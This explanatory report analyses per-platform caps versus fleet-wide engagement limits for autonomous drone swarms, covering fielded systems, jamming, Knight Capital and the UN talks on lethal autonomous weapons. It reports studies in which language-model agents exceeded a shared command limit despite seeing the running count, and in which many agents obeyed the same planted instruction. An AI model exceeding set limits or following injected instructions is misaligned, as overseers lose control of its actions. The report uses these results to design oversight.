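# Fleet-level and per-platform action limits for distributed autonomous forces

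## What is being limited, and at which level

A distributed autonomous force is a military force of many uncrewed machines (aircraft, ground vehicles, boats) that divide a task among themselves. Software, rather than a human, directs most of the individual steps. The best-known kind is the drone swarm. An action limit, or cap, is the maximum number of specified actions that such a system may take before a human decides again. The actions that matter most here are engagements, each of which is one use of a weapon against one target. A force can check a limit on each machine separately or check one limit against the total for all its machines.

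### Swarms and separately piloted drones

Cheap drones still need expensive crews. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. Sixty drones flown this way need sixty pilots, and every attack involves a person.

Swarms loosen that tie. The defence analyst Zachary Kallenborn, in a paper for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), defines a swarm as several uncrewed platforms that pursue a shared objective and autonomously change their behaviour as they communicate with one another. He separates this from "drones en masse", where humans coordinate everything, either live or by programming the drones in advance. The number of drones does not determine which of the two it is, and someone watching from the ground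 could hardly tell. Kallenborn gives the thousand-drone display at the 2018 Olympics as an example of swarm behaviour, whereas Robert Tollast, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes the Chinese light shows that feed fears of drone clouds as entirely pre-programmed (RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*).

Coordination also varies in complexity. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, has a simple version in which the first missile in a salvo attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours so that each can see which drone is ahead of it in the queue and take over if that one misses. A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind may follow it. Nemyx, a program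 from the American firm Auterion, links drones by radio instead. The operator selects a target, the drones attack in priority order, and if one is lost, another automatically takes over its target. A single human choice can therefore lead to one or more uses of a weapon, with the number determined by software.

### What forces had fielded by late 2026

Ruslan Muzychuk, a spokesperson for the Ukrainian National Guard, said Russia used more than 9,600 drones along the front in Ukraine in a single day, up from about 2,500 a year earlier (*Number of Russian drones on front lines has nearly quadrupled*). Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Neither figure measures coordination between the drones.

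Swarms are much rarer. Tollast prefers the phrase "single operator, multi-platform" for what exists today, and judges that forces have not used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. The groups that have flown are small. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer had its first reported success in 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and says it has tested groups of up to 25. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put five bombers under one pilot (Mukhina, *One pilot, five bombers*, 2026). *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo drones that fly their own routes without GPS, while one operator switches between them on a single screen and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

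Larger figures are easy to misread. Alex Fink and James Westlake, who develop such systems, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 (Fink and Westlake 2026, in *NATO Drones*), but this is an industry count of missions, not swarms. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 strike on Russian strategic bombers, used 117 partially autonomous drones, and Tollast calls it only "swarm-like". The 103 microdrones in a US test that Kallenborn dates to January 2017 did make collective decisions, but they were unarmed. Early in 2026, some Ukrainian analysts still put mature swarms of tens of drones two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up.

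In all the armed Ukrainian cases above, a human picks or confirms the target, according to the operators. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a reported exception near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, where ten drones cut their communications link around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input. The report became public in June 2026 and comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The attack he describes is technically plausible, but Kyiv has not confirmed it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the attack as established and puts the dead at two or more, which is more certain than one developer's account allows.

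Governments are planning for far more. The US Department of War wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and in November 2026 it announced progress on the software for this, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*), which the Pentagon hopes to establish by October 2027 (Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*). As of October, Congress had not yet approved nearly $55 billion of planned spending on autonomous systems (UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*). Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises "operational impact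 through AI-enabled swarms".

China's position is less clear. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), an American study of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, found that China had largely lagged the leading military powers in swarm research. A Chinese state electronics group now claims a shift from small demonstrations to systematic deployment, but concedes that swarms that mix air, ground and sea vehicles remain a challenge where an enemy denies communications (Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

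### What jamming does to the links

A radio receiver has to pick a weak signal out of background noise, and a jammer drowns out that signal by transmitting on the same frequencies. Reception depends on the ratio of signal power to jamming power at the receiver, and in open space received power falls with the square of distance. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives a hundred times stronger. Drones deep over enemy ground are therefore the most likely to lose contact. The loss is usually partial. Messages arrive late or in fragments, and one drone may receive messages from another but be unable to reply, so a sender often cannot know whether its message got through. When parts of a fleet can no longer exchange messages at all, the fleet is in a *partition*.

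Distance can also disrupt communications without enemy interference. Tollast notes that video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, which makes relay drones or ground relays critical. Many Ukrainian units have switched to drones that trail an optical fibre and so have no radio signal to jam. These now make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*). But the fibre connects each drone only to its operator, so any coordination between drones has to run through the ground. Kallenborn notes that a central node that collects and distributes data could remove the need for links between drones, but would give the enemy one valuable target.

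### Why cap actions at all

A pilot flying one drone can carry out engagements only as fast as their attention allows. Software that assigns targets to many drones at once removes that limit, so engagements can accumulate while a commander is still looking at the first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who made the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about a swarm attack, said these weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want," a remark quoted by Kallenborn.

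The total may also be a number that nobody chose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that lethal decisions in networked systems arise from the interaction of sensors and platforms, whereas humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a discrete decision. Each engagement might look defensible alone, but an opponent who sees forty burning vehicles cannot know that the commander expected ten, and may assume that all forty were intended. That misreading would be most dangerous where two sides are trying to keep a confrontation limited, and planners are considering swarms in such places. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) explores US use in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. Small Wars Journal compares the risk to a "flash crash", the sudden market fall that trading programs can cause by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. A cap would interrupt such a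 chain on at least one side, after a known number of steps.

A force that runs out of permitted engagements during a massed assault has to wait for a human while the assault continues. A Ukrainian National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud credits Pasika, a system that lets drones fly themselves to an area and wait there for targets, with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too rapid to halt with individual drones. Anyone setting a cap has to weigh the risk of such a delay against the risk of a runaway force.

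A count of engagements also doesn't show whether each one was right. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Even a cap of one engagement would have allowed this. Rules on target selection have to deal with such cases, because a cap only limits how many can occur.

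### The terms

A *platform* is a single machine that can carry out actions, such as a drone, a ground vehicle or a boat. A *planner*, such as Nemyx, is software that assigns actions to one or more platforms. It may run on a ground computer or on the platforms themselves.

The counter records each use of a weapon as one engagement. Two drones that each strike the same truck once make two engagements, and a drone that fires once and misses makes one. A scout that finds the truck and passes on its position makes none. Counting targets or attacks ordered instead would give different totals for the same battle.

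A *per-platform cap* limits the actions of a single drone, vehicle or software agent, which checks only its own count. A drone capped at one engagement can obey its cap without a radio. A *fleet-level limit* applies to the total actions of all platforms and planners counted together. To obey it, a drone must either know something about what the others have done or have been allotted a portion in advance. The number of permitted actions that the fleet shares is its *shared budget*. Both kinds of limit last until a human decides whether to allow more actions and, if so, how many.

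### Sixty drones and thirty engagements

The designs can be compared using a hypothetical force of 60 armed drones in three groups of 20, called A, B and C. Each drone can engage twice, so it is more like a bomber that drops its munitions and flies on than a one-way drone that destroys itself on impact. The government allows at most 30 engagements before a human reviews what has happened.

Together the drones could carry out 120 engagements, four times the 30 that the decision allows. They might do so in a few minutes, but a reviewing officer who needed one minute for each engagement would take two hours to examine all 120. Examining 30 would take half an hour.

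Sixty is more than the sources above show any army flying as a coordinated armed group in routine combat, but it is within the range practitioners propose. Xen and Creedican, one of whom is a former US special operations soldier who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces, recommend battalions that can deploy roughly fifty to a hundred uncrewed systems at once in *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble*.

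### Whether anyone already does this

None of the public accounts named above describes a budget of engagements shared by a whole swarm. They cover how one operator can task many vehicles, how drones avoid choosing the same target, and who confirms a strike. Small Wars Journal summarises the core of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a standard for people and contains no number. A draft text from the UN talks in Geneva mentions numbers of engagements but does not set out a mechanism for counting them across a fleet. Such mechanisms may exist in classified rules of engagement or in a vendor's code, so their absence from public sources is only weak evidence that armies lack them.

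The designs for sharing a budget therefore come from computing, law and finance. Database engineers have worked out how several machines can draw on one total when the network between them fails. Lawyers have rules for when to treat several transactions as one, and banks set exposure limits that span many traders. All three fields have long experience with shared limits, but rarely where an adversary is destroying the machines that keep the count.

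## Why limits on each platform do not limit the total

If a force has N platforms and each may take at most c actions, the whole force may take up to N × c actions. With a cap of two engagements per drone, the sixty drones in the example could still carry out all 120 possible engagements.

Even a cap of one engagement per drone lets the sixty drones make 60 engagements, twice the 30 that the government allows. The only lower cap is zero, because a drone cannot make half an engagement. A government that wants per-platform caps alone to guarantee a total of 30 must therefore disarm some of its drones. It could let thirty drones engage once each, or fifteen engage twice each, and disarm the rest. In general, a total limit of B and a cap of c engagements per armed platform allow at most B ÷ c armed platforms, however many the force owns.

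### When every drone finds a target at once

An officer might object that 120 is only the maximum, and that the force would usually make far fewer engagements because most drones on most missions find nothing to attack. If each drone may engage once and has a 30% chance of finding a target, independently of the others, the force makes 18 engagements on average, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a thousand. On those assumptions, a cap of one engagement per drone would almost always keep the total within the limit, without any radio traffic.

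That result depends entirely on the assumption of independence. If an armoured column drives into the area, all 60 drones may find a target within a few minutes, and the force would then make 60 engagements. A government would probably care most about its limit on such a day.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates the same effect in a company with fifty software agents that buy supplies. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order and can order only so often, and the company accepts at most $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. Ordinary buying stays within that limit. Then a price alert makes every agent a hundred times more likely to order for a twentieth of the day. Every order passed the checks on the agent that placed it, yet the company exceeded its daily loss limit in all 300 runs, ending at 2.4 times the limit on average.

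Mohammadi also varied the number of agents while keeping the company's limit fixed. Ten agents stayed within the limit, two hundred reached 9.7 times the limit, and a thousand reached 48 times. With fifty, two hundred and a thousand agents, the total was about 0.048 of the limit per agent, so it grows in proportion to N, as the formula predicts. At that rate, the company would have crossed its limit at about 21 agents. A fleet could therefore pass every trial at the size its builders tested and exceed its limit later, when more drones are added.

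The shared alert is an assumption, and a simulation cannot show that real agents react together. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs of language-model agents on two public benchmarks. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. Drones with identical recognition software and sensors are probably at least as likely to act alike, though this is an inference from office-type software.

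### Planners that spread the work

A planner can push a fleet's total engagements past a fleet-level limit while every drone stays within its own limit. Suppose an operator orders the planner to stop a column of 45 vehicles, and each drone may engage once. The planner assigns 45 drones. If the cap were two, 23 drones could do the job, but the force would still make 45 engagements. The cap changes how many drones share the work, not the total number of engagements. Dividing one large effect into parts that each stay under a limit is called *decomposition*. Software that searches for the best assignment will do this even if it wasn't designed to evade the cap, because it only considers assignments that respect every cap.

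People can also exceed the total limit on purpose. In one of Mohammadi's tests, an attacker split $1.5 million into orders below each purchasing agent's cap. All of the orders went through, and the company's losses reached 3.9 times its limit. In a drone force, an officer who disagreed with the limit, or an intruder in the planning software, could split engagements among drones in the same way. The individual drones' logs would look the same whether the excess was accidental or deliberate, with one engagement each and no cap broken. A check on the total stops both without anyone having to determine intent.

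Capping each planner instead of each drone has the same problem. If groups A and B each have a planner with a budget of 30 engagements, both planners can count correctly and stop at 30, and the force will still reach 60. A third planner for group C raises the total to 90. This can happen just because two headquarters each apply the same order to their own units. A commander who wants more engagements could also start another planner, much as a trader might open a second account to get around a limit. Trading has legal rules against such splitting.

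### Counts that start again

The number of platforms does not stay at sixty either. If the enemy shoots down twenty drones that have already used both their engagements and twenty replacements arrive, each replacement starts with a count of zero, so the possible total rises from 120 to 160. In a long battle with steady resupply, N is the number of drones that ever arrive, and per-platform caps put no fixed ceiling on the total. A drone that lands, reloads and restarts its software has the same effect if the restart erases its count. Ordinary logistics can cause this, though a commander could also rotate drones to reset their counts.

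Counts can also reset on a timer. Mohammadi simulated an attack spread over three periods against a shared budget that refilled at the start of each one, and 72% of the attack got through. A shared limit therefore gives little protection if it refills automatically. A limit that only a human can renew avoids this, as long as the human reviews everything the force has done, not just the latest period.

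Faulty messages can raise the total too. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that dividing a budget in advance does not by itself prevent overspending when replies get lost, messages arrive twice, or an action finishes after the sender has stopped waiting for it. For example, a planner orders a drone to attack, and the drone fires, but a jammer blocks its report. Having received no reply, the planner records the attack as cancelled and gives the engagement to another drone, which also fires. The ledger, which is the record of what the force has spent, now shows one engagement instead of two, although both drones stayed within their caps and nobody meant to exceed a limit.

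### A proof with two agents

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) shows that no check on each drone can fix these problems if it uses only that drone's own count. The paper concerns teams of AI agents, but the argument applies to anything that spends from a shared total. With two or more agents and a budget B of at least 1, two of the agents can each make a spend that is valid from the same starting point, while the two spends together exceed B.

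The proof needs only one case. Two agents start from a state in which nothing has been spent, and each spends B. Each agent's check allows this because B does not exceed the budget, but together they have spent 2B. Heng illustrates this with a budget of 10 and two spends of 6, which total 12.

Database researchers call a rule *invariant-confluent* if changes that each respect the rule still respect it when combined. "No drone engages more than twice" meets this definition, since pooling the records of any number of compliant drones cannot break it. "The force engages no more than thirty times" does not, because engagements that each keep the force within its limit can exceed that limit when combined.

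In Heng's proof, each agent may spend up to the whole budget B. If each may spend only c, the argument still holds once the agents' caps add up to more than B. With a cap of two and a budget of 30, that takes sixteen of the sixty drones. When the caps add up to B or less, independent checks do protect the total, which is why Heng lists quotas as one remedy, alongside a ledger that refuses any spend over the limit. The proof establishes that an excess can happen, but not how often.

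### Showing everyone the running total

One natural response is to tell every agent how much of the limit the group has used. Heng tested this on TeamBench, a set of software tasks for teams of three AI agents. One agent plans, one runs commands and one checks the result. One task limits the team to 20 commands in total. The same language model, gpt-6-sol, played every role throughout, so only the handling of the limit differed.

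Heng ran each version of that task five times. Teams with no help went over the limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. Teams with access to the live count went over in four of five runs, although the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, all five runs stopped at exactly 20, with between 1 and 32 further attempts refused per run. The teams' average scores did not fall. If enforcement were no better than the visible count, a difference of four overruns to none would occur by chance about once in forty such trials (p = 0.024).

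Those runs came from a batch of 60 that covered four arrangements on three tasks. The live counter was used again in a later batch of 15, and four runs in five again exceeded the limit. In an earlier batch of 27, the software guard worked but counted entries in the task's internal record instead of shell commands, so teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. A force would make the same mistake if it limited launches when its government wanted to limit engagements.

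The study is small, with five runs per version, one model, and one task with a shared limit. The agents did office-type software jobs, where an extra command does little harm, and they could always reach one another. A weapon's control program would normally refuse to exceed its own cap, whereas a language model can read a limit and continue past it. The overrun rates are therefore almost no guide to how often drones would exceed a limit. They are still relevant to any design that shows the fleet's total to a crew or planner and relies on them to stop. The teams in the trial already had one agent for planning and another for checking, and they still exceeded the shared limit until something refused the next command.

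### Knight Capital, August 2012

Finance has a costlier example of an ineffective limit. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges, much as a planner divides a task among drones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated Knight's 1 August 2012 collapse and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

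A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program. A new type of customer order that day triggered it. The program had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was full, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 and never retested the program, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

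Knight's stray trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. No automatic control tied that limit to the router or to a firm-wide ceiling, so the account exceeded it and the orders continued. The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but this information never reached the router.

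Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program there too. Mohammadi's simulation includes a similar monitor, a breaker that halts all the agents once losses reach the limit. With instant information, the breaker stopped the company at 1.03 times the limit. With a delay as long as the burst of buying, the company reached 2.2 times the limit, only slightly less than the 2.4 times it reached without a breaker.

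A US rule already required brokers to block orders that would take the whole firm past a preset limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under it.

Knight's collapse is only partly comparable to a failure in a drone force. Each drone in the example carries two munitions, which puts a physical ceiling on the force's actions, while a server can send orders indefinitely. Knight could have disconnected its router from the market at any moment and could sell the unwanted shares at a loss, but a commander may be unable to reach a jammed drone, and nobody can undo an engagement. Knight's fault also began in a single server with a broken counter, so a working cap on that server, or on each customer's order, would have kept the loss small. The collapse is therefore as much an argument for caps on individual machines as for a limit on the total.

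### What per-platform caps do well

A per-platform cap is the right protection against one machine that runs out of control. If a fault makes a drone treat every warm object as a target, a cap of two stops it after two engagements. A fleet-level limit alone would let a faulty machine use up all 30 permitted engagements, and every other platform would then have to stop as well. The cap adds little for the drones in the example, which run out of munitions after two engagements, but it could matter a great deal for an armed boat or ground vehicle with several hundred rounds.

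A drone enforces its cap by comparing a number in its own memory with a fixed maximum, so the cap still works if the drone is jammed or every other drone in the force is lost. Engineers can test the cap on one drone on a range and expect it to work the same way on identical copies. If an enemy captures a drone and takes over its software, defeating the cap gives them at most the use of that drone's remaining munitions. The number of munitions on board is the most dependable cap, since no software error can make a drone release more than it carries.

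### Which limit covers which failure

| What goes wrong | Does anyone have to intend it? | Cap on each platform | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine fires repeatedly | No | Stops it at c | Stops it only when the whole budget is gone |
| Every drone reacts to the same event | No | Allows up to N × c | Stops the force at the limit |
| A planner spreads one task over many drones | No | Allows up to N × c | Stops the force at the limit |
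| Someone splits an attack to stay under the caps | Yes | Allows up to N × c | Stops the force at the limit |
| Several planners each spend a full budget | No | Allows it | Stops it if the planners share one count |
| Replacements arrive with fresh counts | No | Allows it | Stops it if the old count carries over |
| A lost reply hides an engagement | No | Still holds for each drone | Fails if the record misses the engagement |

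Per-platform caps are enough on their own when someone controls the number of platforms (N) and N times the cap on each platform (c) is no more than the total the government will accept. One-way attack drones make this easy because each can engage only once. A force that launches thirty can make at most thirty engagements, so whoever decides how many to launch also sets the fleet-level limit. That limit no longer holds if a second unit can launch thirty more without permission.

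Per-platform caps are also enough when the total doesn't matter much. If a few armed drones guard sites hundreds of kilometres apart, a government may worry only that one of them could malfunction, and a cap on each drone limits what it could do if that happened.

Per-platform limits alone can hold the force of sixty drones to thirty engagements only if at least half the drones fly unarmed. A government that wants to arm all sixty and allow no more than thirty engagements needs a single count that covers the whole force. It also needs a per-platform cap, so that one faulty drone cannot use up all thirty.

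## Deciding which platforms and planners are counted together

A limit of 30 engagements means little until someone writes down whose engagements count toward it. It could cover twenty drones from one field, or every uncrewed weapon that several allied countries operate in a region. Engagements can shift to forces just outside a narrow boundary, while a wide one makes units that may have no contact with one another compete for the same permissions.

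### From one launch group to a coalition

The narrowest useful boundary is the launch group, the drones that one crew launches together. No drones join the group after launch, and the crew can set the limit before take-off. But the crew can unintentionally get around the limit by launching another group, which has its own limit.

A swarm (the drones coordinating with one another at a given moment) changes as drones join and leave. Suppose each swarm is limited to 30 engagements, and groups A and B merge after making 20 and 5. The merged swarm has made 25 and has 5 left. If it splits again, the halves share those 5, so past engagements have to keep counting through every merger and split. Weapons outside the swarm are a bigger gap. If a scout passes a vehicle's position to an artillery battery, which then destroys the vehicle, the swarm's count doesn't include that engagement. Counting every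 engagement a planner assigns, whether to a drone or to a gun crew, closes that gap.

If the boundary takes in everything under one commander, groups A, B and C share a single limit of 30 engagements, whichever planner directs them, and one person can order all of them to stop. Engagements can still move to a neighbouring command, for instance when a brigade that has reached its limit asks the brigade next door to hit a target between them. Units that have little to do with each other also draw on the same limit, so group A could use all 30 engagements in the north before group C, forty kilometres south, meets an enemy.

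A count across the theatre, the whole region of a campaign, comes close to what an opponent sees, which matters if the purpose is to avoid a misreading. But a limit that covers more commands has to be higher. If a theatre holds ten commands and each needs 30 engagements, the theatre limit is 300, and one command could still take far more than 30 of them. The force of sixty drones could use all 120 of its munitions and leave 180 engagements for the other nine commands. A government that sets a theatre limit therefore still needs a limit for each command.

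Counting a whole coalition's actions together would stop allies from each using a full limit against the same enemy, but allies have different laws and keep secrets from one another. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. Its delegate stressed this at talks in Geneva, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. An ally that reports each engagement as it happens reveals where its drones are and how fast they work. One ally could also use up the shared limit and leave the others unable to fire, which few governments would accept in advance.

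Which platforms and planners to count together depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit exists so that an officer can review events, the group should match what that officer can review. If it exists to prevent escalation, the group should include everything the opponent sees as a single force. Units in different groups can still share software faults, since two brigades running the same recognition program may make the same mistake at the same time. For most forces, the best starting point is probably to count together everything under one commander, who has the authority to enforce the limit, and to set a higher limit for the whole theatre.

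### When the count starts and stops

A limit also needs a period, and calendar periods work badly. If a daily limit of 30 resets at midnight, the force can make 60 engagements in the twenty minutes around midnight without breaching it. A rolling limit of 30 engagements in any 24 hours prevents this, but it still allows 210 in a week without anyone having reviewed the first.

The safer rule is to keep counting until a human has reviewed the engagements, however long that takes. A new operation name or order shouldn't reset the count. If the force ends one operation with 18 unreviewed engagements, the next operation starts at 18.

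Time limits are still useful for withdrawing permission. A commander who approves 30 engagements on Monday knows who is in the area that day, but by Thursday refugees may be using the road. Any unused engagements should lapse. A budget may therefore shrink automatically over time, but any increase must come from a person.

### Who may refill the budget, and on what evidence

The person who refills a budget needs authority over everyone who draws on it. If the commanders of groups A, B and C could each add 30 when they ran short, the force would be back to three separate limits. This is an easily missed drawback of a wide boundary, because the officer with authority over a whole theatre is further from the fighting and slower to reach, while the officer on the spot knows the situation best and has the strongest reason to approve a refill.

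Software should never refill the budget itself. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that states discussed in Geneva, includes a similar measure, under which states should ensure that a lethal autonomous weapon system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The word "significantly" leaves some room for interpretation. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair of the talks said when presenting a revision in September 2026 that he now used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Raising a limit from 30 engagements to 60 would clearly be material.

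The reviewing officer needs to know what the force hit, what it missed, who else was there, and how much of the count is missing. Suppose the record shows 18 engagements, but four drones that took off with two munitions each have reported no engagements and have been silent for an hour. The true figure lies between 18 and 26. Without other evidence, the officer should work from 26, whatever rule governs the silent drones themselves. Some of the evidence should come from outside the planner, because if its recognition software mistook tractors for armoured vehicles, its summary will list them as armoured vehicles.

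How the officer adds permissions matters as much as when. Suppose the force has made 18 engagements, the officer has reviewed 10 of them, and 12 permissions remain. If the officer adds a flat 30, the force can make 42 more before the next review, which would bring the number of unreviewed engagements to 50. If the officer instead caps unreviewed engagements at 30, the force can make 22 more, plus one for each further review.

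This also ties the pace of fighting to the pace of review. If each review takes one minute, one officer can free at most 60 engagements an hour, and a second officer can double that. A commander who expects a massed assault that would require a faster pace can request a higher limit beforehand, while there is still time to debate it.

The more likely failure is that operators approve refills out of habit. The sixty drones carry 120 munitions in total, so the initial 30 and three refills of 30 would use up all of them. Three quick taps would undo the limit, and each would look like a human decision in the log. People under fire who have approved the last five requests will probably approve the sixth. The 2025 draft includes a general measure against automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, but nothing specific to repeated approvals.

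Several checks could help, though none has a public record of use with armed drones. The log can store how long each review took and what the officer looked at, so that a four-second approval of thirty engagements stands out. A commander can require a more senior officer to approve the second refill and a still more senior one the third. Training can include requests that the trainee ought to refuse, since an officer who has never refused one may not do so in battle. A force that refills every half hour should also consider whether the limit was too low for the mission, because a limit of 60 that officers enforce is better than a limit of 30 with refills they approve without real review.

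### One system or sixty

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is a forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties. Its text of 18 December 2025 was provisional because nothing was agreed until everything was. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator taking part in those steps. Under a later clause, states should control the effects of such systems by measures that include restricting the scale of the operation. Scale covers the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

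That wording does not define where one system ends and the next begins. A limit of 30 engagements per system could therefore permit sixty drones a total of 30 engagements if they count as one system, or 1,800 if each drone counts separately.

| How a state reads the force | Number of systems | Most engagements at 30 per system |
|---|---|---|
| All sixty drones and their planners together | 1 | 30 |
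| Groups A, B and C, each with its own planner | 3 | 90 |
| Every drone separately | 60 | 120 (all the munitions on board) |
| Scouts that only find targets, and bombers that only strike where told, each judged alone | 0 | 120 (no limit applies) |

The last row is the strongest reason to assess the machines together. A scout without a weapon can't engage targets, and a bomber without recognition software can't identify them. If each machine is judged separately, a force of such scouts and bombers contains no lethal autonomous weapon systems, even though together they perform every function in the definition.

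The drafting history supports the same reading. In September 2025 the chair's text still read "an integrated combination", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December delegates had added "functionally", which probably means that parts in different airframes count as one system if they work together. The engagement clause also concerns the scale of "the operation", and sixty drones on one task are one operation. However, a drone with its own camera, software and bombs fits the definition alone, and the definition doesn't rule out a system made up of smaller systems, so a state could defend the looser reading.

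If a state defines a system by function, as the drones that work together, an opponent that jams the links may split one system into three, or sixty. The permitted total would then jump from 30 to 90 or 120 when commanders could see least. A state can avoid this by having the launch order list every drone and planner in the system, and by keeping that list fixed until the review.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)'s *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) adopts the December wording. It catalogues scenarios on land, at sea and in the air that states can use to test their rules of engagement or train legal advisers. The compendium deliberately offers no legal conclusions, and its definition leaves open whether several platforms acting together are one system, so the people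 running an exercise have to decide that themselves. They could run the same scenario twice, once with the group as a single system and once with each platform separate, and see whether their lawyers and commanders reach different answers.

### What states agreed in 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report kept a characterisation of the weapons, an affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability and traceability. It does not list limits on the number of engagements among the provisions kept or lost.

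The chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, mentions measures for exercising human judgment and control but does not name a numerical limit or repeat the phrase about a combination of weapons. Anyone drafting a national rule should therefore take the wording from the adopted report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and not assume that the December language carried over.

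Some of the changes matter for counting. According to the United Nations transcript that also contains Türkiye's statement, the chair said hours before adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If personnel name only a class of targets and the system picks among them, the system still falls within the characterisation.

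By implication, the report's description of lethal autonomous weapon systems covers a swarm hunting for any armoured vehicle in a valley, but may not cover the same swarm when an operator sends it against one identified column. A force that counted only engagements by systems meeting that description might then leave out every strike on the column, though an opponent counting wrecks would include them. A fleet-level limit should therefore count uses of a weapon and treat the legal category as a separate question. A commander who has picked out a column of 45 vehicles can authorise 45 engagements against it, so that the size of the exception and the person who approved it are both on record.

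At the CCW's review conference in November, a proposal from Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start negotiating a binding instrument failed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and the convention's consensus rule lets a single country block a decision. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

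The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty. Its proposals come nearest to a fleet-level limit, because Persi Paoli and colleagues quote it as recommending limits on the "duration, geographical scope, scale and situation" of use. In a paper for the September session, summarised in ICRC (2026), it also asked for a ban on systems that target people directly and a rule limiting other systems to objects that are military by nature. A cap on how often a system may engage would complement these rules on what it may hit.

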